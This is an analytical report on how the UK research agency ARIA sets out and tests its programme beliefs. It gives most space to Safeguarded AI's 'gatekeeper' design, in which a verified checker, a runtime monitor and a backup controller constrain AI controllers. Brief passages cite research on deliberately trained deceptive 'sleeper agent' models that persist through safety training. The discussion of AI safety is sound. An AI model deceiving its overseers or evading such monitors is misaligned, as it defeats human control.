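# ARIA's programme theses: stating core beliefs, bets and what would change them

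## How ARIA chooses a research area and publishes its reasons

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK public body that funds scientific and technical research with a high chance of failure. Parliament legislated for it in 2022, and the government launched it in January 2023 with about £800 million, according to ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25* (2025). The *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists 15 programmes approved by March 2026 and reports research agreements worth just over £500 million. The programmes range from robot dexterity to the mitochondrial genome. The Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for work on mathematical assurance, which means proving that an AI system or its output meets a written specification.

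Before ARIA spends money in an area, it publishes its reasons. One document gives the beliefs that make a broad area look promising. A second, the programme thesis, explains what a single programme within that area will try to show and how ARIA plans to fund it. Readers can later compare the results with the reasons, but only if the reasons were specific enough that some result could count against them. How specific they are depends partly on who writes the documents, what form they take and who approves them.

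### What ARIA took from DARPA

Ministers modelled ARIA on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which played a large part in creating the internet. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) from the business department (BEIS) list the features to copy: long programmes built around ambitious goals, managers with wide freedom over spending, and tolerance of failure. The department expected ARIA to reach only a small fraction of its goals. Section 3 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) allows ARIA to give particular weight to large potential benefits even where the research carries a high risk of failure.

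Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, had worked at ARPA-E, DARPA's counterpart for energy, and was wary of copying DARPA too closely. In *Thinking allowed*, a 2024 interview, he told Brightwell that people who want ARIA to resemble DARPA really have in mind "the myths of Darpa". According to ARIA's corporate plan, *The edge of the possible* (2024), staff still interviewed 60 people who had worked at or with DARPA and its sister agencies to learn what makes a good programme manager. One deliberate difference from DARPA is how results reach users. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, expects start-ups to take them to market and does not count on government procurement.

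ARIA's managers, called Programme Directors, are scientists or engineers who choose a direction, design a programme of roughly £50 million, pick the research teams, and cut or expand projects as results come in. They can also award small "seed" grants for ideas outside the programme. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* explains that appointments typically last three years, with a possible two-year extension. Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive in February 2026 after leading an office at DARPA, defends the limit by arguing that a deadline forces people to decide.

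The term limit makes it harder to hold a director to a prediction. The first directors arrived in October 2023 and the first programme projects began in July 2024, so a director on the basic term would see little more than two years of funded work. ARIA talks of impact over a decade or longer, so many of the results that bear on a director's beliefs will come in after that director has left. Safeguarded AI has already passed from its founder to a successor.

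### From a person to a funding call

ARIA chose its first directors before it chose its research areas. It selected eight from about 400 applicants, and their first job was to define an opportunity space, ARIA's term for a broad research area that it considers likely to yield breakthroughs. ARIA describes the steps that follow as a fixed sequence.

The director first drafts the opportunity space and publishes it for comment. The founding directors did this within about two months of arriving. On 30 November 2023, ARIA invited the public to read the documents and asked what the directors had missed and whom they should talk to (ARIA, 2023). The directors also gathered comments through lab visits, meetings, and one- or two-day workshops where outside experts could challenge their plans.

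Directors' plans could change a good deal at this stage. Gemma Bale and Sarah Bohndiek, two biomedical physicists who share a directorship, arrived with healthcare in mind and ended up with a space about measuring the climate. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who defined the Mathematics for Safe AI space and founded Safeguarded AI, reported a smaller but more technical shift. Tom Henzinger, a leading academic in the verification of neural networks, told him that checking systems while they run would be critical as those systems grow. Dalrymple concluded that every checking process his programme relied on would have to work fast and during operation. Both accounts are success stories that ARIA selected for its 2024 plan, though they do describe specific changes.

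Next the director writes a programme thesis, with objectives and an approach, and publishes that for comment too. The proposal then goes to ARIA's leadership team for approval. Expert reviewers at arm's length from the agency advise the team, using evaluation criteria. The Board makes sure that a sound process exists and that staff follow it, but does not pick programmes. The framework agreement between ARIA and its sponsoring department, which ARIA (2025) attached to a reply to a member of the public, leaves the choice of programmes to the agency rather than to ministers. The ethics policy attached to the same reply also requires directors to form a view of the likely social benefits and risks of their programme, which both the leadership and the outside reviewers consider before approval.

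After approval, ARIA opens a funding call. Reviewers from inside and outside the agency assess the bids, and the director recommends a portfolio of projects that work together. The first call opened in March 2024, about five months after the directors started.

In this sequence, approval applies to programmes. ARIA's description includes public comment on an opportunity space, but no formal decision by reviewers that its beliefs are sound. Outside experts first act as judges when a director asks for money, and by then the beliefs are background to the proposal.

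### Three tests for an area

An opportunity space has to pass three tests, which ARIA published in November 2023. It must be important if true, meaning it could lead to a significant new capability for society. It must be under-explored relative to its potential impact. And it must be ripe, meaning new people, perspectives or resources could change what is possible.

ARIA illustrated the tests with a robotics space called "Smart machines need smarter bodies". For importance, it said that the share of the world's population aged 65 and over will triple between 2000 and 2100, causing labour shortages, especially in physically demanding work that robots could do. For neglect, it argued that progress in sensing and computing is improving robots' "brains", but useful machines also need better bodies. For ripeness, it cited advances in AI, control, materials and manufacturing that allow designs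 that noise, loose manufacturing tolerances or complexity had ruled out.

The example is clear, and it also shows that the tests can be easy to pass. Under "important if true", ARIA considers how much a success would be worth, regardless of how probable it is. That suits an agency with a mandate to take risks, but a space can pass even if its central idea is false. The robotics entry on neglect is weaker than it looks. It gives a reason to want better robot bodies, but the test requires evidence that few people are working on them, such as a comparison of funding or of research groups. The entry on ripeness is the easiest to check, because an engineer could assess whether the new materials and methods permit the proposed designs.

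Later wording dropped the conditional. In the 2024 corporate plan and on ARIA's *How we work* web page, a space must be "highly consequential for society". The older phrase was more candid because it made the doubt explicit.

### What the two documents contain

An opportunity space document has three standard parts. It begins with core beliefs, numbered statements of why work in the area should be worthwhile. In Mathematics for Safe AI, for instance, these concern mathematical proof and scientific modelling as a route to safe AI. The observations that follow are facts and trends that the director reads as signs that the area is important, neglected and ripe for work. The document ends with sources, the publications that shaped the director's view.

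The programme thesis is longer and more committed. It opens with the thesis "simply stated", a summary of what the programme will try to show, and then sets out the full technical case. A funding plan divides the work into strands, which ARIA calls technical areas, and indicates what kinds of team ARIA wants for each. The director also lists open questions that readers can help with and notes how the thinking has evolved.

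ARIA bases the thesis on a checklist that it presents as a chemical reaction. The "reactants" are the knowledge, talent and institutions that the programme needs. The "reaction design" covers funding, critical steps and timescales, and the "activation barrier" is the reason the work is unlikely to happen or succeed without ARIA. The "products" are what a successful programme would yield, and the "energy released" is the value to society and the forces that would keep the work going after the funding ends.

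For a reader who wants to check ARIA's reasoning, the open questions and the note on evolution are probably the most useful parts, since most funding documents present a plan as if it had been complete from the start. But an open question only identifies something the director does not know, and doesn't commit the director to doing anything once it is answered. The note on evolution records a change of mind after it has happened. None of the five elements of the reaction covers failure, and neither document, in the form ARIA used for Safeguarded AI, has a section on what result would lead the director to give up a belief.

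### Seven spaces set in advance

ARIA changed the first step on 3 August 2026, when Fisher announced seven opportunity spaces in ARIA's note *Opportunity spaces* and said new directors would no longer spend their first months defining one. The seven replace 14 earlier spaces, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). Fisher's reason was that directors in separate spaces kept converging on the same technologies and engineering problems. Existing programmes and funding continue unchanged.

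In an earlier recruitment advertisement, ARIA said a director's first task was to "define or evaluate an opportunity space". In its 2026 advertisement, ARIA asks a third group of directors, who start in May 2027, to design programmes "within ARIA's existing opportunity spaces", though it still encourages applicants who are unsure where their idea fits. But Rico Chandra, from the second group, had already joined an existing space in 2025, the climate-measurement one that Bale and Bohndiek defined.

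Under the old arrangement, a named scientist wrote down a set of beliefs and then spent about £50 million acting on them, so anyone could see whose beliefs they were. The new spaces belong to the agency, and a new director signs only the programme thesis. The premise above it, that breakthroughs are likely in the area, is now attributed to the agency instead of a named scientist.

This has some merit because the agency outlasts a director's three-year term, so somebody will still be in post to answer for the premise when the evidence arrives. Several directors can also try different approaches under one heading, which would test an area better than a single programme. A director who inherits a premise may find it easier to call it mistaken than the person who wrote it would. But that director has less reason to examine it, and no individual has the job of withdrawing it. There will be little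 evidence either way until the third group has run programmes for a year or two.

The new statements are also harder to test. ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* page now lists Safeguarded AI under a space called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Alex Obadia, a director from the second group, had defined a space of that name around a specific idea, which ARIA summarised as extending formal security reasoning into the physical world. That idea could fail, because the physical world might prove too messy for the methods. The August 2026 version, two sentences long like the other six, calls for "building blocks that let humans and machines thrive together", and it is hard to think of a finding that would count against it. Fisher describes the spaces as hypotheses about the future and expects some to mature and others to evolve. She does not mention closing any, although a year earlier ARIA had described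 "exiting the less promising ones" as part of its method.

### What outsiders can see of the approval

ARIA calls its approach "building in public". It publishes opportunity spaces and theses before it opens a funding call, and it publishes the projects it funds. It also posts quarterly spending disclosures on its website, which include a £30,000 contract for a consultant to help with "discovery" for a second programme on plants (ARIA, 2026).

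The decision between the thesis and the funding call is much less visible. ARIA's published commitments do not include releasing the reviewers' names and reports, the leadership's reasons, or the proposals it turned down. The corporate plan mentions "clear evaluation criteria" for programmes but does not set them out. In its latest annual report, ARIA added "programme selection and challenge" to its top strategic risks and recorded that executives had revised the minimum standards for approval. The entry does not give the old or the new standards.

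Outsiders also cannot use the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request documents from public authorities. ARIA is outside that law because Parliament never brought it in, and the ARIA Act has no clause declaring an exemption. Schedule 3 of the ARIA Act is evidence of this. For certain other laws, including data protection, it defines a public authority as a body under the 2000 law "or" ARIA, which would be redundant if ARIA were already such a body. BEIS confirms in its notes that ARIA is treated the same as those bodies under those other laws.

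ARIA's exemption from freedom of information (FOI) requests was contentious from the start. The News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption* describes a Lords debate in which Viscount Stansgate cited a briefing from the Information Commissioner's Office, the FOI regulator, that strongly advocated allowing requests. 5 Essex Chambers' *Looking Behind the Curtain* (2022) reports that in May 2022 the Commissioner decided the government could not withhold the evidence behind its choice. openDemocracy, the news site that had fought for the material, published it in *Revealed* (2022), along with experts' view that it confirmed "how weak the government's case is". ARIA says the reason for the exemption is the administrative burden that requests would place on a small team. Its staff grew from 53 to 86 in the year to March 2026, so this argument is weaker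 than it was but still has some force.

ARIA can be scrutinised in other ways. The Secretary of State can require information from it, the National Audit Office audits its accounts, and ARIA's papers count as public records. Members of the public can make requests under the Environmental Information Regulations, and ARIA publishes all its replies, according to a House of Lords statement recorded in Hansard's *ARIA* (2025). These requests have produced information about the climate programmes. One reply, about research into cooling the climate, had the framework agreement and ethics policy attached. The review of an AI programme would seldom count as environmental information, so an outsider who wants to know why ARIA backed Safeguarded AI has to rely mainly on what ARIA's directors chose to write down.

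## Core beliefs, bets and falsifiers

ARIA's documents mix several kinds of statement, which a reader has to sort before checking them. Core beliefs give the reasons for working in an area, and observations are the facts and trends that the director cites in support. A bet is a claim that a programme spends money on and that its results could support or undermine. An open question is something the director admits they don't know. A falsifier is a result or event, named in advance, that would lead the author to give up a belief or a bet.

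ARIA uses "beliefs" and "observations" as headings, and its theses list open questions under "What we are still trying to figure out". ARIA has no heading for falsifiers, a term from the philosophy of science.

*Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2023), the founding document of the Mathematics for Safe AI space, contains examples of most of these. It states a core belief that mathematical proof is a critical but underexplored foundation for verifying AI. Dalrymple supports this by noting that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mention keywords related to proof or similar formal methods. Others could repeat such a count, but he names neither the keywords nor the conferences. Researchers who verify neural networks also publish at specialist meetings outside AI, which the count excludes.

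One of the observations is really a bet. Dalrymple writes that it may be impossible to formally verify a fully general AI, but that people can probably use such an AI to write specifications for ambitious tasks and then to find solutions they can certify. No fact available in 2023 could settle that, and Safeguarded AI later funded work to find out. The document invites comments but has no list of open questions and no falsifiers.

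### Three beliefs and what would count against them

Dalrymple writes each belief as a premise followed by a conclusion, which is ARIA's house style. The four beliefs in ARIA's *Collective Flourishing*, a space about how societies make decisions, have an arrow between the premise and the conclusion. The arrow usually means "so we should" rather than logical implication. The tests suggested here are inferences from Dalrymple's wording, and ARIA has not adopted them.

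His first premise is that future AI systems will be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation. He concludes that society needs new, unproven technologies to certify that "cyber-physical" AI systems, which control physical machinery, bring the intended benefits without the harms. A long plateau in AI progress would count against the premise, but he gives no date or threshold, so it is unclear how long the plateau would have to last. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premise alone, because governments could reduce the need for certification by restricting dangerous systems, as could companies by keeping them away from critical equipment. It is also narrower than the premise, since an AI system could do great damage through persuasion or hacking without controlling any machinery.

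The second belief is that ordinary testing will be too unreliable for certifying AI systems, because they may exploit situations beyond human experience or comprehension, and that mathematical proof offers a better foundation. Dalrymple's best evidence is that Go programs far stronger than any human still have surprising weaknesses. This is a good argument against relying on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. But researchers found the weaknesses by training an opponent to look for them, which is also a form of testing.

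He goes too far in claiming that the statistics behind benchmarks are sound only for an infinitely large test set. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate under the same conditions is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean tests put it below roughly one in 1,000. But this bound applies only under the tested conditions, and a capable system in the real world will meet conditions that no tester sampled, and may even create them.

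Proof has a similar problem. A proof about an AI system relies on a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, and a system that can exploit situations its designers never imagined may find one that the model leaves out. So the second belief's conclusion depends on the third belief, that good enough models are possible. The second belief's premise would look wrong if evaluators could use tests to forecast how often advanced systems fail in new settings, and their forecasts held up over several generations of AI systems. Three or four years might be enough to find this out.

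The third belief is the hardest to test. Its premise is that "it will eventually be possible" to build rigorous, auditable models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a programme's failure to build such a model in five years, or in 50, would not refute the premise. Only a proof of impossibility could, and terms like "human flourishing" are too vague for anyone to construct one.

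The conclusion that researchers should start building the models now doesn't follow either. Something that becomes possible in 2100 may not be worth starting in 2023. Dalrymple also needs to claim either that the work has a very long lead time or that partial models are useful along the way. His examples of AI-assisted modelling in cancer and fusion research support the second claim, but both are narrow physical problems with no social component. A falsifiable version of the thesis would name one system to model, the largest acceptable error, how long an outside engineer may take to audit the model, and a target year.

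### Gur's case for beliefs that only set a direction

Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, told the writer Eric Gilliam in an interview published by the Good Science Project that core beliefs are meant to mark out a productive area for bets, not to serve as predictions. A board member had asked him whether one of ARIA's biggest risks was funding the wrong programmes. Gur replied that this was not a risk, because ARIA exists to make speculative bets and nobody can know beforehand which will succeed. It can go wrong only by betting in an unproductive direction. Anyone who accepts the beliefs, he argued, must also accept that the area could produce enormous value, so ARIA can make large and small bets inside it without worrying about each. When a director finds that 5% of the work looks valuable, the director should shrink the rest and expand that 5% tenfold.

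Gur also wants bets that divide experts. He reasons that other funders will probably support an idea everyone likes, so ARIA would add nothing, and that an idea nobody likes is probably bad. He looks for ideas with a minority of believers whom a review panel working by consensus would outvote. His example is ARIA's Synthetic Plants programme, directed by the plant physiologist Angie Burnett. Leading synthetic biologists asked her why they should bother with plants, which carry multiple copies of their genomes and are hard to engineer, when work on mammalian cells was going so well. She held a workshop for about 50 people from the two fields. According to Gur, none of the synthetic biologists there had ever talked to any of the plant scientists, and at least two researchers who had thought the idea a waste of time went on to build serious collaborations.

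This is a good argument for having one agency that doesn't fund by consensus, but it doesn't help much in choosing ideas, because a bad idea with a few devoted supporters divides experts just as a good one does. The workshop story shows that a director with money can change what scientists work on. It is still unknown whether engineered plants will be worth the attention.

The obvious objection to Gur's account of beliefs is that they can never be shown to be wrong. A programme's success counts partly in favour of the belief behind it, but its failure counts only against the bet. Yet by Gur's own reasoning, the direction is the only thing ARIA can get wrong, so it most needs checking.

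People can judge a belief by its record over many bets. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists are right not to drop a central assumption after one failure. But he thought a line of research was degenerating if its defenders kept explaining failures away and stopped predicting anything new. By that standard, several failed programmes in one space, each explained away differently, would discredit the beliefs they shared. ARIA has also paid for dissent. Its *A dive into science entrepreneurship* records that in spring 2024 ARIA offered up to £500,000 each for ideas that "align with or contradict our beliefs" about nature-inspired computing.

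The reply works in principle, but it requires a series of bets and someone to track the results. By March 2026 most of ARIA's opportunity spaces had a single approved programme and two had none, so few beliefs had been tested by more than one. In its latest annual report, ARIA says it now evaluates programmes every year and scales, adapts or stops them as evidence comes in. It doesn't mention a similar review of the beliefs.

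### A measurable target

Suraj Bramhavar's programme on AI hardware, Scaling Compute, looks much easier to test because it has a numerical target. In *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, Bramhavar (2023) proposed to develop the algorithms and circuits for AI hardware a thousand times cheaper than existing machines. He reasoned from natural systems, which typically combine memory and computation, make use of noise, and run without a clock. Earlier "neuromorphic" chips mainly copied the first of these features, and Bramhavar bet that combining all three would bring much larger savings. He listed as an open question whether the targets were far enough beyond what industry would achieve in three to five years.

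After taking comments, he concentrated on the cost of training AI models. Most hardware research was already on inference, which means running a trained model, so training was neglected.

The field then changed, and Bramhavar (2025), in *Moving Targets in AI*, pointed to new OpenAI models that improve their answers through repeated inference and to advances in training methods at the Chinese company DeepSeek. His target covered pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. He wrote that he and his colleagues had "failed to specify (or predict)" that training would take three forms, each with different hardware demands. He asked the 12 funded teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical one, such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly chose to keep cost, arguing that it does most to determine whether anyone adopts a technology. ARIA also decided to fund a team to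 track the cost of commercial hardware until the programme ends in autumn 2027.

ARIA's September retrospective, *Scaling Compute* (2026), gives no figure for any cost reduction so far. Most of the results it describes are things ARIA has set up: the 12 projects, the benchmarking, and a £50 million Scaling Inference Lab, to which the government has committed at least £20 million more. The lab plans to build an experimental hardware rack every six months and compare it with commercial systems. In its first three clusters, engineers are trying to get useful performance from cheaper and older graphics chips, combine different kinds of processor, and connect processors through optical switches. These could all save money, but none depends on noise or clockless computing, so a saving would be weak evidence for Bramhavar's original bet.

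A project in ARIA's *March update* is a better test. Its researchers are developing a "thermodynamic" chip that uses physical processes to invert matrices. In 2023, Bramhavar called matrix inversion promising but said nobody had yet shown working hardware for it or compared such hardware with digital alternatives. ARIA's retrospective does not report such a comparison.

The target has also shifted. In 2025 Bramhavar described it as the cost of training large models. In the retrospective, ARIA describes it as the cost of "running" large-scale AI, which he had passed over as already well funded. ARIA may have used the word loosely, and its *Scaling Compute* web page refers only to the cost of AI hardware. But before anyone can judge in 2027 whether the programme hit its target, ARIA will have to specify which cost it is measuring and which year's machines it is comparing against.

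Missing even a fixed target would not falsify the bet, because hardware that was 100 times cheaper would fall short of the goal by a factor of ten and still be a major success. To make the bet falsifiable, Bramhavar would have to name a second, lower threshold at which he would conclude that copying nature is not worthwhile.

### Grounds for stopping in other theses

Mark Symes, who directs the climate-cooling programme, comes closest to publishing a falsifier. In *Exploring Options for Actively Cooling the Earth*, Symes (2024) writes that ARIA will count the programme a success even if it only proves that every method is infeasible at scale or has effects "indistinguishable from natural background processes". A method such as brightening clouds over the sea can therefore fail on either of these grounds, or on safety if researchers cannot adequately limit its risks. Symes requires teams that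 propose physical experiments to explain how their results would help validate or invalidate the method, and to publish negative results unless doing so would probably harm the public.

Symes can be this open about failure partly because he doesn't claim that any of the methods work, whereas Dalrymple was arguing for a particular approach and had more to lose. Symes does argue that the risks of remaining ignorant about cooling methods are greater than the risks of researching them, but he offers no comparable test for that claim.

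In *Accelerated adaptation*, a draft programme thesis on helping wild species cope with environmental change, Wurm asks the funded research teams to list early warning signs of failure and the risks that should make them stop. By default, their results should match or beat the 99th percentile of what unaided natural processes achieve under the same stress. Wurm also states his own key assumptions. One, which ecologists could test, is that every loss of a species reduces the resilience of the whole ecosystem.

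ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a thesis on AI agents that deal securely with one another, has a revision log. One entry records that the team updated its open questions and dropped "AI Game Theory" as a core pillar of the research, but gives no reason.

### Exams and preregistration

DARPA has a set of questions for anyone proposing a programme, drawn up by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s. The proposer has to explain the aim without jargon, describe how the job is done today and where current practice falls short, and argue that the new approach will work. They also have to say who would care and set out the risks, the cost and the time needed. Finally, they have to give the midterm and final "exams" that will show whether the work is succeeding.

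ARIA's checklist for a thesis includes much of the same material but leaves out the exams. ARIA does set tests for projects once they are under way. In Times Higher Education's *Amid funding discord*, Jacques Carolan, who directs ARIA's neurotechnology programmes, says that ARIA sets milestones early and monitors progress. This helps a director manage teams, but someone who reads only the thesis may never see the milestones. Putting exams in the thesis would let outsiders follow progress too. However, a director can set an easy exam. Failing an exam also doesn't show that the direction was wrong, only that an approach did not work in time.

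Preregistration, which is common in medicine and psychology, constrains researchers more. Before they collect data, they put their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis in a dated public register. Readers can then tell a prediction from an explanation the researchers thought of afterwards. Researchers may depart from the plan, but they are supposed to disclose any changes and explain them.

A programme thesis already has some of these features, because ARIA publishes it with a version number before funding begins. Bramhavar's 2025 article also resembles a disclosed departure from a registered plan. But ARIA's documents usually lack a rule for interpreting the result. For Scaling Compute, Bramhavar could have registered a specific training task, the baseline machine, a final date and the saving below which he would give up the bet. When the teams' work moved towards inference, he could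 have added a second task and kept reporting results for the first.

A full analysis plan would suit few ARIA programmes, since directors are supposed to change course as they learn. But a director can register a single prediction and still change everything else.

### The beliefs in August 2026

ARIA had a natural occasion to review Dalrymple's beliefs in August 2026, when it merged his space into Trust Everything, Everywhere. In a note on the web page for his *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), ARIA states that the "beliefs and observations" that defined the space "still hold" and that the space's remit continues in full.

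As written, this is hard to accept for the observations. The 0.4% figure covers conferences held in 2023 or earlier, and ARIA gives no newer count. Dalrymple also observed that much of the work combining AI with proof was "becoming feasible only this year", which can only have been true in 2023.

It is hard to think of anything that could have happened in under three years to make ARIA withdraw the first or third belief. The second was more likely to be falsified because it includes the claim that proof is underexplored. That claim will become false if Safeguarded AI draws enough researchers into the field, and ARIA should be glad to retract it. Repeating the keyword count would be an easy way to check how close that is.

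When Fisher announced the new spaces that month, she wrote on ARIA's website that the opportunity-space model "has been tested". As evidence, she said that directors had launched 15 programmes, funded more than 200 teams and helped start new companies. Those figures show that directors can turn beliefs into funded work, but they are not evidence for or against those beliefs.

By then ARIA had changed the course of Safeguarded AI, but it still saw no reason to revise the beliefs. On Gur's account, this would happen if a bet had failed or become outdated but its direction was sound. It would also happen if no result could count against the beliefs. Determining which explanation is right requires a closer look at what the programme bet on.

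## What the 2024 Safeguarded AI thesis bet on

The programme's central bet was that people could use advanced AI to build the safeguards for advanced AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets an autonomous system act only if a checked proof bounds its risk. He wanted to show that this could work for many valuable uses of AI, starting with narrow ones such as balancing an electricity grid or running a supply chain.

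### How the gatekeeper works

The work starts with a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. For a power grid, this would describe how demand, weather and equipment faults affect the supply. AI assistants help engineers write the model, and people review every change, as in code review. Dalrymple limits these assistants to roughly human-level ability, presumably so that the reviewers can follow what they propose. The model has to cover risks with a known probability, such as a transformer failing, and also unknowns whose probability nobody can estimate. For the unknowns, it includes a range of possibilities without assigning likelihoods to them.

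The next step is a safety specification, which defines, in the language of the model, the outcomes to avoid and the highest acceptable chance of each. In Dalrymple's example, the AI controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. He wanted the people affected to deliberate over such limits, because proving that a system meets a bad specification doesn't make it safe.

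Engineers then train a controller for the task with a method that favours ones that are easy to verify. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification under every starting condition the model allows. This system can be far more capable than any human, because nobody has to trust it. It must produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning detailed enough for a simple program to check. Programmers can formally verify this checker, so it should reject a faulty or deceptive proof. When a proof fails, engineers can use the counterexamples to train the controller further.

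If the proof passes, the operator deploys the controller. Dalrymple also wanted software to monitor whether incoming data still fit the model. In one design he cites, a verifier checks each action before the controller takes it, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the verifier rejects the action or runs out of time.

With this design, people don't have to trust the most powerful AI in the process, but they still have to trust the model, the specification and the checker, which is the easiest of the three to get right.

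### Why Dalrymple thought testing was not enough

Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour in two ways. In evaluations, or "evals", they put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. Dalrymple accepts that both can find problems, but argues that finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe on prompts nobody tried. Users also build deployed models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which multiplies the situations testers would have to cover. Red-teaming scales badly because it takes a lot of skilled labour.

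He adds that existing safety techniques "empirically cannot be relied upon", even in combination. His evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on language models that stay deceptive through safety training. The researchers trained the models to be deceptive, so the paper shows that safety training can fail to remove deception, but it doesn't show how often deception arises naturally.

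A proof can cover infinitely many conditions, which no set of tests can do. It doesn't cover anything missing from the model it relies on, but an auditor can read that model and look for gaps.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the alternatives. Evals and red-teaming are methods for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, whereas Dalrymple's early applications were narrow control problems. Grid engineers already use simulation, safety margins and backup equipment, and a gatekeeper would have to improve on those.

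### Three sceptical claims

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas (TAs) and named a sceptical claim for each to challenge. He described the demonstration that would rebut each claim, but didn't say what result would lead him to accept it. The failure conditions suggested here are inferences from his wording.

The 2024 TA1, which covered tools, challenged the claim that nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety. Dalrymple promised a tool that experts without mathematical training could use to write models and specifications for their own fields. Models from different fields would also have to work together, so that, for example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a power-grid model. The demonstration would fail if grid engineers or epidemiologists still needed a mathematician's help, or if each linked pair of models needed custom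 work. It would also fail if experts often found that a controller could satisfy their finished specification while doing something they considered dangerous. This last result would be the most damaging because it would directly support the sceptics' claim, whereas a clumsy interface might only need redesigning.

The 2024 TA2, on machine learning, was meant to answer the claim that even if people could specify safety, training an AI system that provably met the specification would not be economically competitive. The promised result was a trained controller for a complex and important system, with a provable limit on its risk. It would have to outperform uncertified controllers in normal operation and cope better when things went wrong. This is the most testable of the three promises because it includes a comparison. A certified controller that was safer but slower or costlier would have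 failed, as would one whose proven limit was too loose to be useful. However, Dalrymple required the result only in simulation, where the model and the "world" can be the same thing, so success would not have shown that the model was accurate. ARIA later cancelled this area and moved its funding to tools, as Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

For the 2024 TA3, on applications, the sceptics' claim was that nobody would use provably safe systems because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. Dalrymple promised to get an organisation to maintain "an actual production deployment". If no organisation is running one when the programme ends, the demonstration will have failed. A single user would refute the literal claim but would be weak evidence about the wider economy, especially if ARIA was paying. Elsewhere in the thesis, Dalrymple set a less demanding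 goal for the end of the programme, a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. A trial that never entered service could meet that goal without answering the sceptics.

He also wrote that the programme would be valuable if any one of the three demonstrations succeeded. That is reasonable, since a good modelling tool would be useful without a gatekeeper. But the central bet requires all three, because a gatekeeper needs a specification, a competitive controller and a willing user. If ARIA reports one success, the programme could therefore be valuable even if the central bet fails.

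### Objections to modelling the physical world

Critics focused on the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, May 2024) describes a family of approaches, including the gatekeeper, that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dickson (2024) replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can represent the physical world in symbols accurately enough.

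Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis attributing roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would still have left about 80% of the risk. Makers of self-driving cars have strong financial reasons to offer a proof that their cars will not crash, but none does.

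Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The modellers would also need detailed measurements of the body's initial state. Dickson accepts that AI will help find proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will help with models and measurements.

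Ammann, a co-author of the May 2024 paper, answered him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. If engineers need to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the model doesn't have to specify the actual temperature as long as its upper limit is right. She calls this a "sound overapproximation", meaning that the model allows everything that could really happen, along with some things that couldn't. Such a model doesn't need complete starting measurements. If it turns out to be wrong, a monitor can detect the mismatch and switch control to a backup.

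For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether a sequence codes for any protein that could help it enter a human cell. Researchers could then reject every sequence that might, without simulating a body, though they would also reject some useful gene therapies. This is far easier than what Dickson describes, but it proves less, because a sequence can be dangerous without helping anything enter a cell. For instance, it could code for a toxin that a person swallows. In a comment on her post, Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggested a simpler safeguard in which a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences that a safety board had already approved. Engineers could verify that much more easily, because the board would make the biological judgements.

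Ammann says the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electricity grids. She does not expect it to produce safe chatbots. For early applications, Dalrymple similarly wanted problems whose science was already settled, whose behaviour was predictable in principle, and whose difficulty came mainly from the number of components.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks this concession undermines the argument. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show the model matches reality. Replying to Ammann, he complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when asked if the method is feasible, and to powerful general AI when asked why it matters. He called the proposal "vaporware" and said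 he would love to see a demonstration. He also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

He is wrong about monitoring, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. His complaint about scope is much stronger. Ammann's best reply is that many narrow applications could together protect important infrastructure, limiting the damage a dangerous AI system could do. That is plausible, but it is a more modest goal than the "viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI" that Dalrymple expected if all three demonstrations succeeded.

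On present evidence, Dickson is right about human bodies and open-ended social settings, but the question is still open for grids and similar systems. Field data could help settle it. Any behaviour a monitor records that a supposedly sound model had ruled out is evidence of an error in the model. If such errors kept appearing in a well-understood field after several rounds of correction, that would be good evidence against the bet. Failure-free data would take longer to be persuasive, because confirming a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 by observation alone, with 95% confidence, requires about 30,000 independent runs without a failure.

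### The race as a game

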